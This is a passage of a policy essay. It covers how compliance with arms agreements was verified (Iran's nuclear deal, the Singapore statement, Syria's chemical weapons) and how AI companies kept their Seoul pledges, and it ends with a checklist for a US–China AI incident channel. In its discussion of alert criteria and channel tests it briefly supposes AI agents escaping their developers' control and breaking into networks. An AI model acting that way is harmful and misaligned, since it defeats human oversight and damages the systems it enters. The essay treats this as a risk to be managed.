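Iran then had to finish a list of physical tasks before the United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had completed the tasks, and the sanctions relief began the same day. Because relief depended on this confirmation, Iran could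 get it sooner by working faster, and the United States did not have to rely on Iran's word.

This sequence protected the United States at the start but gave Iran little protection later. The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the deal's main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Trump still withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, without using the deal's dispute procedure. He objected to the terms themselves, including their expiry dates and the lack of limits on missiles. Iran stayed within the limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for another year and exceeded it in July 2019.

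Iran and the United States could both reverse the steps they had taken. Iran still had the centrifuges it had removed, and an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. The parties to an AI agreement would probably face the same problem, since switched-off chips still work. Destroying or exporting the chips would be harder to reverse, much as the uranium shipped to Russia was harder for Iran to recover than the centrifuges in storage.

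### The Singapore statement, 2018

Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un signed a joint statement in Singapore on 12 June 2018. It committed North Korea to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but it didn't define denuclearization, set a date for it or include any means of checking compliance. The next day, Trump wrote that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat" from North Korea.

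The United States then cancelled a large military exercise with South Korea planned for August, and in July North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War. Outsiders could see both, but neither affected North Korea's weapons. Kim's government never declared its nuclear sites or materials. Such a list would have helped an enemy choose targets, so the refusal alone did not prove that Kim was insincere.

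The IAEA reported in August that North Korea's nuclear work was continuing. In December, North Korean state media said that denuclearisation also meant removing the American nuclear threat to the country, a broader meaning than Washington intended. A second summit, held in Hanoi in February 2019, ended early. Kim had offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the most important UN sanctions, and Trump thought that was too much relief for what Kim was offering.

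Observers could see by the autumn of 2018, before the Hanoi summit, that the agreement was not moving towards inspection, because North Korea had not made a declaration. The return of the remains made progress look better than it was, because it was the only item in the statement that North Korea could complete without giving up anything military.

### How inspectorates respond to a breakthrough

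Inspectorates usually react cautiously to a summit because they can't start work without a mandate, access and money. On the day of the Singapore summit, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that the agency was ready to verify whatever the countries concerned asked it to, subject to its board's approval. In 2017, the agency had set up a team to prepare for a return to North Korea, but the team never went because no agreement gave it access.

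The agency got all three with Iran. Its board authorised the new work on 25 August 2015, six weeks after the deal, provided funds were available. Amano estimated the cost at €9.2 million a year and asked member states to contribute.

When an inspectorate already exists, the process can be much quicker. On 14 September 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the UN Security Council approved arrangements on 27 September, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. By the end of October, Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable. The inspectors later found gaps in Syria's declaration that remained after years of further questions.

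The United States had to build its own inspectorate for the INF Treaty. It created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 and trained the staff while the Senate was still considering the treaty. That is a good precedent for AI, because no international body now has a mandate to inspect data centres. Governments that expect to agree to limit AI training could begin hiring inspectors before negotiations end. A budget request for inspectors would be better early evidence of their intentions than a speech.

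Inspectorates also word their findings narrowly. In January 2016 the IAEA stated that Iran had taken the actions specified in eleven numbered paragraphs of an annex, but it did not state that Iran no longer wanted a bomb. Its report on Iran's past a month earlier also addressed acts. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and it found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. To interpret a report that inspectors have "confirmed" an AI agreement, a reader needs to know which acts they confirmed and on what date.

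### What AI companies did after their pledges

AI companies have a longer record of public commitments than the US–China dialogue. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model approached them. Four more companies joined later.

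METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, was among the 12. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they went to Seoul, so at most nine companies published one because of their pledge. The number could be lower, since some of those nine might have published one anyway.

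Publishing a framework is roughly equivalent to agreeing on the text of a treaty, which is the first stage. It doesn't show that the company follows the framework. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which also covered transparency about testing. Google said it had honoured them, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

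Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined an earlier set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. Wang's group wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average company earned just over half the available points. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

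These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero. They are therefore poor evidence that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, and much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details secret, but they could let an independent auditor confirm that the measures exist. The 83% may also overstate compliance, because a company can earn points by describing a practice it applies only some of the time.

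Company pledges are weak evidence of whether a state would keep a promise. A company answers to customers, investors and courts, but a government deciding whether to break a limit on training would think mainly about its rival. The government's most sensitive work might also be in classified programmes, which company frameworks don't cover.

Companies can also change their frameworks without anyone else's consent. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible for a company facing competitors, but a state that reserved the same right in a treaty would be promising very little.

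In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years after their May 2024 talks without another official dialogue on AI. The change of president in Washington explains part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that a first meeting is weak evidence that a second will follow.

### A checklist for the US–China understandings

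Only one of the dates below, that of the G20 summit, comes from the two governments. Another comes from American law, and the rest are deadlines an observer could reasonably set.

| By | What to look for | What silence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | An AI item in both governments' accounts of the G20 meeting | Very little |
| 31 December 2026 | The date of the November exchange and the names of the officials who attended | The officials probably held no separate session |
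| 23 January 2027 | A joint text on the incident channel | There is probably no detailed written agreement |
| 31 January 2027 | A named contact office in each capital | A mildly bad sign, since the two sides may have exchanged names in private |
| 25 March 2027 | A test of the channel that both governments confirm | The channel is probably not working |
| 25 September 2027 | Matching criteria for sending an alert | The first alert will be easy to misread |

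The G20 summit takes place in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). China's list of outcomes from September had said only that the two leaders intended to attend each other's summits. The leaders already have a full agenda, since AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce would probably be left to this meeting. They could easily omit AI from their public accounts while officials kept working on it. Xi's absence would be a bad sign for the whole relationship but weak evidence about AI in particular.

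**The November exchange.** According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the leaders' meeting would itself advance the AI dialogue, so Washington may count the meeting as the promised exchange. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has practical or strategic value for both. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. But China called off even these talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. For the AI dialogue, a date for the next session would be more encouraging than positive statements about the last one.

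A US law requires the State Department to publish international agreements within 120 days of their taking effect. The law also covers non-binding documents likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. If the incident channel has a joint written text that took effect on 25 September, the deadline for publishing it is 23 January. If none is published by then, a text might still exist, because the department might have decided that it was not significant enough to require publication.

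Publishing the name of each government's contact office would reveal almost nothing sensitive, and the choice of office would be informative. A finance ministry could pass on a message about a runaway model but would need other agencies to interpret it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives this lack of expertise as one reason the existing crisis lines are unsuitable. Choosing an office with technical staff on duty at night would suggest that the governments expect to use the channel.

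Six months is a generous allowance for a first test of the AI channel. The US–Soviet hotline went into service on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the two governments agreed to set it up. The AI channel reached the 71-day mark on 5 December 2026, and neither government appears to have announced that it is open.

The test should come without warning, because the defence telephone link between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent that has broken into a network could do a great deal of damage in that time. A successful test would show that the equipment works and that someone is on duty, but not that Beijing would answer during a quarrel. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing rarely uses its crisis lines in actual crises, whereas Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times. Beijing did not answer American calls in 2001, after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese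 fighter collided near Hainan, and it left the defence link unused during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. An unanswered call in a real incident should therefore count for more than several successful tests.

Silence about a test would also be much more informative than silence after the G20. Suppose an observer thinks the channel is equally likely to be real or hollow. If a real channel has an 80% chance of producing a confirmed test by March and a hollow one has a 10% chance, silence lowers the probability that the channel is real from 50% to 18%. If the chance that both governments mention AI after the G20 is 50% with a real channel and 40% with a hollow one, silence after the G20 lowers the probability only from 50% to 45%.

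**Alert criteria.** This item has the latest date because Washington and Moscow took eight years to agree on a threshold for their warnings. The United States and China could reasonably keep technical details secret but still publish broad categories, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control, and those categories need to match. EconoTimes reported that Bessent described an agenda for the talks that included checks before release and human authority over important decisions, and that China's public summary listed neither.

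The checklist has no separate deadline for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI because neither government has promised to put it in writing. It could appear in the action plan for the wider relationship or in a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. A sentence on human control would be stronger confirmation in the memorandum than in the action plan, because it would commit the armed forces, which have to carry it out. If both documents are published and neither mentions human control, observers should treat the understanding as one official's account of a conversation.
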